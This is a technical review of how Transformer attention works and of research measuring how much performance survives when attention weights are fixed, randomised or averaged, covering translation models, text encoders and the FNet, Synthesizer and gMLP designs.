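# Fixed attention patterns in Transformers: how much performance remains without input-dependent attention

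## Attention weights and what it means to fix them

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models descend from it. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For every new text, the network computes tables of weights that set how much each token draws on every other token. People usually attribute much of the Transformer's success to these text-specific weights.

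When the attention weights are the same for every text, Transformers keep a large part of their performance on many tasks, but very little on tasks that require looking something up in the text. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced every computed table of weights in six trained language models with an average one, and scores on six language tasks fell by 8% on average. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) fixed a quarter of the tables in a small model halfway through training, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended up 0.77% higher. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) fixed the weights at random values. The resulting network judged the sentiment of reviews slightly better than an ordinary Transformer (93% against 91%), but retrieved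 a value from earlier in the sequence only 11% of the time, against 100%.

These are quite different interventions, and the numbers mean little until it is clear what each one fixes and what it leaves alone.

### One layer, step by step

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original design. It adds a signal for the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for word order. Each layer in a stack then revises these vectors in turn.

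Inside a layer, attention comes first. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to set the weights. Values carry the content that travels. To find how much one token draws on another, the layer takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. Without the division, scores would grow with d: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. A softmax then turns each token's scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is:

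```
A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
output = AV
```

The matrix A is the attention pattern. Each row holds one token's attention weights over the sequence, and AV is the resulting weighted sum of values. A model that generates text from left to right sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

A layer runs several such units, called attention heads, side by side. Each head has its own three matrices and its own pattern, and the original design has eight heads per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. A residual connection adds the result to the vector the token already had, so the old content remains even when attention contributes nothing. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, then applies two matrix multiplications, setting negative numbers to zero between them. It processes each position separately, so attention is the only channel between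 tokens.

In translation models, this channel carries information between tokens of the same sequence (self-attention) and from tokens of the source sentence to tokens of the translation (cross-attention).

### A three-token example

Suppose a head processes the sentence "dogs chase cats" and its queries, keys and values are single numbers, so that d = 1. The query for "cats" is 1 and the keys for the three tokens are 1, 0 and −1, so the scores for "cats" are also 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 4.09. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are 6, 3 and 0, the output at "cats" is 0.67 × 6 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.09 × 0, or about 4.7.

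Suppose one word changes and the sentence becomes "wolves chase cats", where "wolves" has the key −1 and the value 12. The scores are now −1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output is about 4.3. The new word has changed both the weights and the values they combine.

A fixed pattern P takes the place of A and ignores queries and keys altogether. In this one, each token averages itself and everything before it:

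```
      1     0     0
P =  1/2   1/2    0
     1/3   1/3   1/3
```

For the first sentence, PV gives 6, 4.5 and 3 at the three positions. For the second it gives 12, 7.5 and 5.

| Sentence | Pattern | Weights at "cats" | Output at "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | computed | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 4.7 |
| wolves chase cats | computed | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 4.3 |
| dogs chase cats | fixed | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |
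| wolves chase cats | fixed | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.0 |

The output still changes with the sentence, because the values do. Li and colleagues base their method on this. They fix a head's weights but keep training the matrices that produce and combine its values, which make up the value path. The value path does more than the toy example suggests, since from the second layer upwards the values already contain information that the lower layers have mixed in and the feed-forward layers have transformed. Every word can therefore still influence every other in a network with fixed patterns, but the attention weights no longer depend on what the words are. "Wolves" gets a third of the weight at "cats", and any other word in its place would get the same.

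### Ways of obtaining a fixed pattern

Papers use "fixed", "constant" and "static" for patterns with very different origins. The most literal approach is to set the attention weights by hand instead of learning them from data. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, did this for seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer, using rules that depend only on position. The encoder is the half of a translation model that processes the source sentence. One head puts all its weight on the previous token, and another puts all of it on the next. Another covers the earlier context, skipping the immediate neighbour, with weights proportional to the cube of the position. For example, the sixth token of a sentence gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

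Random patterns don't come from data either, and they aren't based on any idea of what a useful pattern might look like. Dong and colleagues drew theirs before training and never updated them. They started each matrix from the identity, which on its own would leave every token with only its own value, and added random numbers, corrected so that every row adds up to 1. Some entries are negative, which softmax weights never are.

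A pattern can also be learned in training and still be the same for every input. MLP-Mixer, which has no queries or keys, learns its mixing matrix as an ordinary parameter. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares it with a Transformer on synthetic tasks. MLP-Mixer learned a linear map about ten times faster than the Transformer but did worse on cellular automata, where each cell depends on its neighbours, probably because it has to learn the dependence on neighbours separately for every position. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes a model that keeps its queries and keys but computes them from one fixed sequence, either random vectors or 2,048 tokens of web text, so every input gets the same pattern.

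Averaging starts from a model already trained with input-dependent attention. Hassid and colleagues ran each model over a collection of texts, recorded every head's pattern on each text, and took the mean, entry by entry. In the example above, the mean of the two computed rows at "cats" is 0.44, 0.41 and 0.15, which fits neither sentence well. Averaging changes a head little if its pattern hardly varies between texts, but it spreads the weight over many words if the head attends to a different word each time. Because the averaged patterns come from the query-key computation they replace, this method can show how much a trained model relies on input-dependent weights, but not that a model could have done without them from the start.

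In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged attention weights by word instead of by position. Their table records the average weight that a token of one type, say "cats", gives to a token of another type, say "dogs", when both are present. To use the table on a text, they look up the entries for its words and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, if "cats" gave 0.4 to "dogs", 0.2 to "chase" and 0.2 to "cats", the rescaled weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, regardless of the order of the earlier words.

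This differs from the usual sense of "fixed" in two ways. The table is constant, but the attention weights still vary with the words in the input. Adler and colleagues also replaced the values with averages per word type, which none of the other methods do. They tried the substitution for the 1,000 most frequent token types in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from all stages of training. Up to about the hundredth training step, it barely reduced performance. The reduction then grew steeply through the period in which Pythia's induction heads form. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, after "Mr Okafor ... Mr", it raises the chance of "Okafor".

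### Interventions that only look like fixed patterns

When the query and key matrices are frozen at random values, the attention pattern still changes from text to text, because the frozen matrices multiply the current text's vectors. Dong and colleagues tested networks on associative recall, in which the model sees key-value pairs and must return the value belonging to a queried key (given "k 4, m 9, t 2" and then "m", the answer is 9). A network with frozen query and key matrices scored 97%, while one with a random fixed pattern scored 11%.

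Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to nearby tokens, an option that Vaswani and colleagues already considered for long texts. It fixes which tokens may receive weight, but the head still computes the weights within the window from the text.

Removing a head sets its output to zero, so no information moves through it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this in an English-Russian translation model by multiplying each head's output by a gate and training the gates to close where possible. With 38 of the 48 encoder heads removed, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU. (BLEU scores the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100; the full model scored just under 30.) This shows that the remaining ten heads are enough, after further training, to nearly match the full model's score, but it doesn't show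 whether the other 38 had fixed or changing patterns.

The terminology is also confusing. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, report that "disabling" some heads of BERT, a widely used text encoder, improved its scores. In one case, disabling a whole layer raised the score by 3.2 percentage points. But they disabled a head by giving every token the same weight, 1/L in a text of L tokens. This is a fixed pattern by the definitions used here, and information still flowed through the head. Spreading weight evenly can also do more damage than switching a head off. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found this in the tested layers of Mistral-7B, an open language model, after taking the weight that heads place on a few default tokens and spreading it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens.

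### Why researchers tried it

The idea came from looking at trained models. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded the attention patterns of its 144 heads. On average, four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the weight went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. The separator occurs twice in a typical 128-token input, so an even spread would give it about a sixty-fourth of the weight.

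Voita and colleagues found similar heads in translation models. They classed a head as positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice one token back or one token ahead. These heads were also among the most important for the translations, and their largest weight averaged above 0.8. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's attention patterns by shape, labelling about 400 by hand and training a classifier on them. They estimated that between 32% and 61% of patterns, depending on the task, varied with the text in a way that no simple shape described. The rest were stripes on neighbouring tokens or separators, mixtures of the two, or blocks covering one sentence of a pair. Raganato and colleagues concluded from observations like these that if training on millions of sentences produces a head that attends to the previous token, that pattern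 might as well be fixed before training.

This is a sound reason to run an experiment, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that the weights do not need the text. Clark and colleagues also found a BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, compared with 40% for the best fixed-distance rule. When a word is not a noun, the same head mostly puts its weight on the separator. Doing so seems to switch the head off. When its weights are averaged, such a head can look as if it always attends to the separator, even though whether it does so depends on the text.

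Stricter definitions of a positional head also do not guarantee a fixed pattern. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) contrasts heads that respond to specific locations with heads that respond to specific symbols wherever they are. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) gives a formal version of this distinction, in which a head is positional on a given input when its scores depend on where the other tokens are and not on what they are. Under this definition, the current token's content may still change the weights.

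Heads like those found in 2019 still appear. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), which studies a newer attention design that compresses keys and values, lists previous-token heads with scores of 0.95 to 0.97. But such heads may be less typical of large generative models. Oskin classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their weight while processing novels. About 60% of the weight went to default tokens such as the first one in the text, much as BERT's goes to separators. Excluding these tokens, 214 heads attended most to the previous token and 490 to content words at least 65 tokens back. Hardly any head attended to only one kind of target, and in the median head the main target received just 23% of the remaining weight.

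How well attention weights can be fixed depends on how much they vary between texts, which their averages don't show. Li and colleagues measured this variation in a small language model. The heads that varied least spread their weight more widely than other heads in the same layers, and put 19% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. The measure favours diffuse patterns to some extent, because small weights have less room to vary.

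### Measuring what remains

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 65% accuracy, and with 60% accuracy after all its attention patterns are fixed. It has kept 92% of its original accuracy. But it would have kept 77% even if it were only guessing at random, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Even the coin is too generous a comparison. A model without attention still knows which words occur in the question, because a classifier can pool the separate word vectors at the end. Say that such a model reaches 57%. Attention then added eight points in the original model, and three of them survive. The relevant floor is this no-attention baseline: the score of a comparable model in which tokens exchange no information. It gives a recovered share:

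```
                   fixed-pattern score − no-attention baseline
recovered share = ----------------------------------------------
                   full-attention score − no-attention baseline
```

Here it is 3/8, or 38%, for a model that "keeps 92%".

The choice of measure can change real results just as much. Hassid and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with averaged patterns and with a no-attention baseline in which each token draws only on itself. On recognising names of people and places, the scores were 0.92 with full attention, 0.89 with averaged patterns and 0.55 with the baseline. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, they were 0.78, 0.69 and 0.63. The averaged patterns keep 97% of the full-attention score on the first task and 88% on the second, but they recover 92% and 40% of the gap between the baseline and full attention. Removing the heads altogether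 gave a score of 0.66 on the second task, and using that as the baseline lowers the recovered share to 25%.

The usual score for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers report the loss itself, called log perplexity, which makes gaps look small. On Wikipedia text, Dong and colleagues report a log perplexity of 2.78 for an ordinary Transformer and 3.73 for the random fixed pattern, which correspond to perplexities of 16 and 42. The recovered share also depends on the scale. If full attention gave a perplexity of 20, a fixed pattern 40 and no attention 100, the share would be 75% on perplexity and 57% on the loss, so two results are comparable only if they use the same scale.

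## Translation models trained with hand-written attention patterns

In 2020, two research groups trained translation models with hand-written self-attention patterns, and both got translations almost as good as an ordinary Transformer's. The translation models of that time suited the experiment because researchers could fix one of their three kinds of attention without changing the other two. The three kinds were self-attention in the encoder, self-attention in the decoder (the half that writes the translation one token at a time), and the decoder's cross-attention to the source text.

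### Seven rules and one learned head

Raganato and colleagues fixed self-attention in the encoder only. Three of their seven patterns put all the weight on a single token: the current one, the previous one or the next one. The other four spread it over the earlier context, the later context, the whole sentence with most weight near its end, or the whole sentence with most weight near its start. These four use cubic weights like those in the earlier example. In the pattern for the earlier context, token i gives token j the weight

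```
A(i, j) = j³ / (1³ + 2³ + ... + (i − 2)³)     for j ≤ i − 2
```

and gives every other token zero. An eighth head in each layer computes its pattern from the text as usual, and so do all the heads in the decoder.

On English-German, the model with eight learned heads per encoder layer scored 25.02 BLEU, and the one with seven fixed heads and one learned head scored 24.63. Fixing the eighth head as well removed all query-key computation from the encoder but barely changed the score (24.64), which was about 0.4 BLEU below that of the model with eight learned heads.

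The results for other language pairs depended on the amount of training data. On Vietnamese-English, where data was scarce, the fixed patterns scored three points higher than learned attention, 29.16 against 26.15. A likely explanation is that a model doesn't learn good attention patterns from a small corpus, so it helps to build in a rule like "look at the previous token". On German-English, with plenty of data, learned attention scored higher, 34.10 against 33.50.

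Raganato and colleagues concluded that fixing the encoder heads does not hurt translation quality. This understates their loss of 0.6 BLEU, since Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, treated a drop of 0.5 BLEU as significant on standard test sets. Wang and Tu removed parts of trained translation models one at a time and found that models trained on more data had fewer unneeded parts. If that also holds for input-dependent attention patterns, fixing them should reduce translation quality more as the training data grows.

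### A bell curve over the neighbouring tokens

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed self-attention in the decoder too. They had looked at a trained model and found that most of its heads put their largest weight close to the current token. So they gave every head a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a position c:

```
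weight on token j = (1 / √(2π)) · exp(−(j − c)² / 2)
```

The centre c is the previous, current or next token. The token at the centre gets a weight of 0.40, its two neighbours get 0.24 each, the tokens two steps away get 0.05 each, and tokens further away get almost none. You et al. cut the curve off at the edge of the sentence without rescaling it. For example, the first token has no predecessor, so in a head centred on the previous token, its attention weights add up to only about 0.3.

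Where the fixed attention is centred matters more than whether attention is learned or fixed. The best configuration centres the encoder heads on the previous and next tokens, and the decoder heads on the previous and current ones. It scored 30.3 BLEU on a small English-German dataset, against 30.0 for learned attention. A configuration that centres all heads in the top and bottom layers on the previous token scored only 27.4. You et al. chose the best configuration using the same development set that produced the 30.3 score, so its lead over learned attention is weak evidence. They used that configuration on all other datasets without further tuning, so those results are a fairer test.

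| Language pair | Training pairs | All attention learned | Self-attention hard-coded | All attention hard-coded | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German (small) | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German-English (small) | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English-Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese-English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
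| English-Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian-English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English-German (large) | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English-French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Hard-coding self-attention lowers BLEU by an average of 0.1 on the six smaller datasets, and by 0.5 and 1.2 on the two large ones. Together with the German-English result of Raganato and colleagues, this suggests that input-dependent self-attention helps more when there is more training data. The trend may well continue with larger datasets, since You and colleagues used less than a third of the 35.5 million English-French pairs that Wang and Tu trained on. The table shows nothing like the three-point gain on Vietnamese-English, though. With about 200,000 training pairs, the effect of hard-coding ranges from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.7.

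The shape of the curve has little effect on BLEU. Limiting the curve to three tokens gave 30.1 BLEU on the small English-German set. You et al. also tried replacing the weighted average with a copy of one neighbour's value vector in each head. This version scored 29.8 on English-German and 31.4 on English-Romanian, where the full curve scored 32.4.

### How much of self-attention's contribution remains

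You and colleagues also trained a model with no self-attention in either half. Its encoder processes each source token in isolation, and its decoder sees only the token it has just produced, plus whatever cross-attention brings in from the source. On English-Romanian this model still reached 27.0 BLEU. With that score as the baseline, the recovered share is

```
(32.9 − 27.0) / (33.0 − 27.0)  =  5.9 / 6.0  ≈  98%
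```

On the small English-German dataset, the model without self-attention scored 22.8, which was 7.2 points below the model with learned self-attention. Using hard-coded attention patterns raised the score by 7.5 points, slightly more than that gap.

These shares are imprecise. The whole gap on English-Romanian is only six BLEU points, so a random variation of 0.3 BLEU would move the share by five percentage points. The baseline is also high, because every decoder layer can still attend to the entire source sentence. In a model with just one cross-attention head, removing the hard-coded self-attention cut the score from 30.3 to 15.0. Full cross-attention evidently makes up for much of the loss of self-attention, so the 98% applies only to what self-attention adds on top of it.

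You et al. suspected that the feed-forward layers compensate for the fixed patterns. To test this, they trained English-Romanian models with and without these layers. In the four-layer models, removing them lowered BLEU by 1.8 with learned self-attention and by 3.2 with hard-coded self-attention, so the model depends more on them when the patterns are fixed. Feed-forward layers can't move information between tokens, but they may select what is useful from the information a fixed pattern brings in. This is a guess, since the experiment measures only how much the model needs these layers.

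Hard-coding self-attention saves little computation. The English-Romanian model translated 6% more sentences per second and fitted 17% more tokens into a training batch. Even removing self-attention raised the speed by only 12%, because the large feed-forward layers account for most of the computation. The paper's headline gain of 30% comes from the model that also cuts cross-attention to a single head.

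### Errors that BLEU does not show

A model can drop a "not" or get a verb ending wrong without lowering its BLEU score much. You et al. therefore tested their large English-German models on LingEval97, a collection of correct German translations, each paired with a copy that contains one deliberate error. A model passes an item if it assigns the correct version a higher probability.

With hard-coded self-attention, the model did worse on ten of the thirteen error types, though never by much more than three percentage points. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened with the distance between subject and verb. The largest loss was on sentences missing the negation "kein" (91.4% to 88.3%). You et al. report that hard-coded models are better at noticing a negation that doesn't belong, but their figures support this only for "kein", and the models are slightly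 worse on inserted "nicht" and negating prefixes.

The agreement result would be expected from patterns that reach only a few tokens. But information can travel further through several layers. If it moves two tokens per layer, it can cover twelve tokens in six layers. That may be why the BLEU gap between learned and hard-coded self-attention was about the same for long sentences as for short ones when You and colleagues grouped the test sentences by length. However, even the long sentences in these tests are short compared with a document, and the average length in all the datasets is below 30 tokens. The results therefore don't show how well fixed local patterns would work when the relevant word is hundreds of tokens back.

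### Why position is a poor guide between languages

Cross-attention needs a different rule, because the source and the translation usually differ in length. "Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation" multiplies each position in the translation by the ratio of average source length to average translation length. In the English-Japanese data, this ratio is 22.9/16.0, or 1.43, so for the seventh Japanese token the heads centre their curves on the ninth, tenth and eleventh English tokens.

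Scores dropped by 3.5 to 10.1 BLEU compared with hard-coding self-attention alone. English-Japanese lost about half its score, while English-French lost only 9%. Differences in word order probably explain part of this gap, but the amount of data also matters, since English-German lost 30% with the small dataset and 17% with the large one.

The German for "I think that she bought the bicycle" is "Ich glaube, dass sie das Fahrrad gekauft hat". "Bought" is the fifth English word and "gekauft" the seventh German one. With the English-German length ratio of 0.96, the heads at position seven centre on the fifth, sixth and seventh English words, so one of them centres on "bought". If the bicycle is old and red, "gekauft" moves to position nine ("das alte rote Fahrrad gekauft"). The heads then centre on "old", "red" and "bicycle", and none gives "bought" a weight of more than 0.05. The previous token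 is a useful place to look within a sentence almost regardless of the words, but the right place to look in another language depends on what the words are and which of them the decoder has already translated. Longer sentences leave more room for such shifts, and the fully hard-coded model fell further behind as sentences got longer.

Cross-attention also controls how much the source sentence influences the translation. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied a German-English model that often put its cross-attention weight on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. They found that the value vectors of these tokens are close to zero, so a head that attends to them brings in almost nothing from the source. The model does this when the translation so far already determines the next word, as with "gentlemen"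 after "ladies and". Fixed weights can't make this adjustment because they don't change with the input.

Experiments on trained models gave similar results. When Voita and colleagues trained gates to switch off heads in all three kinds of attention, encoder self-attention heads were switched off first and cross-attention heads lasted longest. The findings on decoder self-attention are mixed. Wang and Tu ranked it as the least important component, but Voita and colleagues found it almost as important as cross-attention for news text, though not for film subtitles, whose sentences are much shorter.

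In *Rethinking Attention*, Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention layers of a trained Transformer with feed-forward networks trained to imitate them. On English-German, replacing self-attention in both the encoder and decoder lowered BLEU from 25.7 to 24.6, but replacing only cross-attention lowered it to 11.5. Unlike fixed patterns, these networks can respond to content, because each one reads the whole sentence at once, up to a limit of 50 words. The largest have 41 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in the attention layer they replace. Since they still imitated cross-attention poorly, ignoring content may be only part of the problem with hard-coded cross-attention, although these networks have just one hidden layer and a deeper one might do better.

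Even so, a model with only one learned cross-attention head comes within 1.1 to 3.3 BLEU of the ordinary Transformer (last column of the table). The head is in the final decoder layer and computes its weights from the text. All self-attention is hard-coded, and the other decoder layers have no cross-attention. The final layer was a sensible place for the head, since Wang and Tu, and also Voita and colleagues, found cross-attention to be most important in the upper layers. For models with more learned heads, You and colleagues found that it is better to spread them over several layers than to put them all in one.

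### Training a model around a fixed pattern

These experiments can't show whether ordinary translation models rely on their computed self-attention weights. A network that has fixed patterns from its first training step learns to work with them, while an ordinary network may come to rely on input-dependent attention for things that other parts of the network could have done.

Removing attention heads from a trained model can lower its score much more than training a model without them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed all but the best head from the last cross-attention layer of a trained English-French Transformer. Its score fell by 13.56 BLEU from 36.05, even though the other five cross-attention layers were intact. An English-French model that You and colleagues trained with only one cross-attention head in total scored just 3.2 points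 below its fully learned counterpart. The two models differ in size and training data, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. The pruned model lost more because it had learned to depend on the heads that were removed.

Removing self-attention heads from the same trained model did much less damage. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. Removing heads doesn't test whether the remaining ones could have fixed patterns. The two 2020 studies do show that a model can learn to translate single sentences nearly as well without input-dependent self-attention, provided it keeps some learned cross-attention.

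### Translation without cross-attention

Many current translation systems have no cross-attention. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, note that decoder-only language models have become central to high-quality translation. These models process the source and the translation in a single module (*Beyond Decoder-only*, 2025). The source sentence is an earlier part of the same text, so self-attention also has to find the right source word.

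A small number of heads seem to specialise in attending to the source word being translated. Fuxa and Macháček needed such heads for a live speech translation system, which must not translate words before the speaker has said them. They scored every head of Gemma-4, an open language model from Google, by how often its largest weight on the source falls on that word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. In a set of test prompts, even these heads put only about 17% of their weight on the source sentence. Most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt.

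In *Translation Heads* (2026), Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter most to translation across 20 language directions. In a Gemma model with about a thousand heads, five to ten stood out. Some of these carry the meaning of the source sentence and others carry the choice of target language, with little overlap between the two groups. Setting the outputs of the most important heads to zero harmed translation far more than zeroing randomly chosen heads.

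How easily a fixed pattern could replace such heads depends on their roles. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes source heads, which concentrate on the words to be translated, from heads that attend to cues such as the name of a language, and from positional heads, which spread their weight evenly over the whole input. A uniform pattern could probably replace a positional head. A source head does the same job as cross-attention in the older models, so a rule based on position would have the same problem with word order. The 2020 finding that self-attention can be fixed therefore can't be assumed to hold for these models, and separate tests on generative models are needed to find out how many of their heads could use a fixed pattern.

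## Text and image encoders trained with a fixed mixing step

The translation models of 2020 still had learned cross-attention. An encoder such as BERT has no cross-attention, so once its self-attention patterns are fixed, none of its attention weights depend on the text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers trained several such encoders from scratch. These nearly matched ordinary Transformers at judging sentiment and classifying images, but usually did worse on tasks that involved comparing two pieces of text.

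Text encoders are usually pretrained to predict hidden words in a large collection of text (masked language modelling), then fine-tuned on labelled examples of a specific task. Most of the papers report scores after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

### Patterns learned once for all texts

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, removed the query-key computation from self-attention and tried two replacements. In the random variant, each head has a table R with one number for every pair of positions, and its output is

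```
output = softmax(R) V
```

The numbers in R start out random. Training then either adjusts them along with the rest of the network or leaves them frozen, but in both cases every text gets the same pattern.

In the dense variant, a small network computes each token's scores for all positions from that token's vector. The weights at "cats" therefore depend on the word "cats", but not on whether the sentence begins with "dogs" or "wolves". This pattern is not fixed, although both variants are called Synthesizer.

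| Test | Ordinary attention | Random, trained | Random, frozen | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German (BLEU) | 27.67 | 27.27 | 23.89 | 27.43 |
| English-French (BLEU) | 41.57 | 41.12 | 38.31 | 41.39 |
| Language modelling (perplexity) | 38.21 | 40.60 | 50.52 | 40.88 |
| GLUE (average score) | 83.5 | 75.1 | not reported | 72.0 |

On English-German translation, the trained pattern lowers BLEU by 0.4, about the same drop You and colleagues saw with hand-written bell curves on their large English-German dataset. Freezing the random numbers lowers BLEU by nearly four. The similarity to the hand-written patterns may not be a coincidence, since on the language modelling task the trained tables came to give more weight to nearby tokens. These translation models also kept ordinary cross-attention, which Tay and colleagues could not replace in most cases.

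For texts of up to 512 tokens, each head needs a table of 512 × 512, or 262,144, numbers. Tay et al. also built R as the product of two matrices with eight columns each, which would need only 8,192 numbers at that length. This version scored 27.30 on English-German and 41.12 on English-French, so the patterns needed for translation seem to be simple.

The trained pattern does badly on GLUE. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports the same split in an independent test using *T5*, an encoder-decoder model. The trained random variant lost only 0.2 BLEU on English-German translation but fell from 71.7 to 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Tay et al. point out that in many of these tasks the encoder reads two texts joined end to end, so its self-attention has to relate one text to the other, as cross-attention would. When they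 added the learned table to the computed scores instead of replacing them, the GLUE average was 84.1, slightly above that of ordinary attention.

### A Fourier transform in place of attention

Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, used a mixing step with nothing to learn. They replaced every self-attention layer of BERT with a Fourier transform, the standard method for breaking a signal down into waves. For N tokens, numbered from 0, the transform along the sequence gives position k the sum

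```
X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·nk/N)     over all tokens n
```

The factor that multiplies token n at output position k has real part cos(2πnk/N), where N is the number of tokens. This is a wave that completes k cycles over the sequence. Position 0 gets the sum of all tokens. In a four-token text, the real parts of the weights at position 2 are 1, −1, 1 and −1. FNet also applies a transform along the entries of each token's vector, and keeps only the real part of the final result. Every token contributes to every position, but there is no value matrix to train, so most of the learning has to happen in the feed-forward layers.

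FNet averaged 76.7 on GLUE, which is 92% of BERT's 83.3. A version with no mixing scored 49.3, and FNet closes about 80% of the gap between that version and BERT. However, 49.3 is too low a baseline. In Lee-Thorp and colleagues' published code, the classifier uses only the output at the first position, which holds the same special token in every text. Without mixing, nothing from the text reaches that position, so the model gives every text the same answer. It scored 48% on sentiment, where even a classifier that pools separate word vectors should do much better than chance.

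Pretraining gives a fairer comparison because the model predicts each hidden word at that word's position. Without mixing, it can do little more there than guess common words.

| Mixing step | Hidden words predicted correctly | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention (BERT) | 68% | 100% |
| Fourier, with attention in the last two layers | 63% | 91% |
| One learned matrix per layer | 62% | 89% |
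| Fourier (FNet) | 58% | 82% |
| Frozen random matrices | 26% | 24% |
| None | 13% | 0% |

The random matrices also connect every token with every other, so those connections alone can't explain FNet's result. Lee-Thorp et al. conclude that the mixing needs some structure. Adding parameters did not make up for the missing attention. A larger FNet with more than twice as many parameters as the standard BERT predicted 63% of the hidden words.

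With 512-token inputs, FNet trains 80% faster than BERT on GPUs and 70% faster on TPUs. The Fourier step alone is about twelve times as fast as self-attention on GPUs, but the feed-forward layers take up most of the remaining time, so removing the mixing step entirely would make training only slightly faster.

Using attention in the last two of the twelve layers raised the GLUE average to 80.6, and the model still trained 40% to 50% faster than BERT. Accuracy at deciding whether a passage answers a question rose from 80% to 88%, compared with 91% for BERT. In shorter training runs, two attention layers helped more at the top of the network than at the bottom, and each additional pair helped less than the one before.

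### A fixed mix followed by a multiplication

gMLP, which Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, came closer to BERT. It learns one mixing matrix per layer and merges mixing and feed-forward processing into a single block. In the version comparable to a standard BERT, each block works as follows:

1. It expands each token's vector separately, from 512 numbers to 3,072, and applies a nonlinear function.
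2. It splits the expanded vector into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂.
3. It normalises Z₂ and mixes it across positions with the learned matrix W, then adds a learned bias b.
4. It multiplies Z₁ by the result, entry by entry.
5. It projects the product back to 512 numbers and adds the block's original input.

Steps 2 to 4 form the spatial gating unit:

```
s(Z) = Z₁ ⊙ (W Z₂ + b)
```

Training starts with W close to zero and b at one, so the multiplication changes almost nothing at first. Each block processes its tokens separately until training gives W useful values.

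W is the same for every text, but the multiplication makes the influence of other tokens depend on the current one. Suppose W gives two earlier words a weight of 0.5 each, their entries in Z₂ are 4 and 2, and the bias is zero, so the mix is 3. If the current token's entry in Z₁ is 2, the output is 6, as if both weights had been 1. If the entry is 0, the output is 0 and the earlier words contribute nothing. A fixed linear mix can't adjust their influence this way. But the multiplication scales the whole mix, so it can't move weight from one earlier word to the other as attention can.

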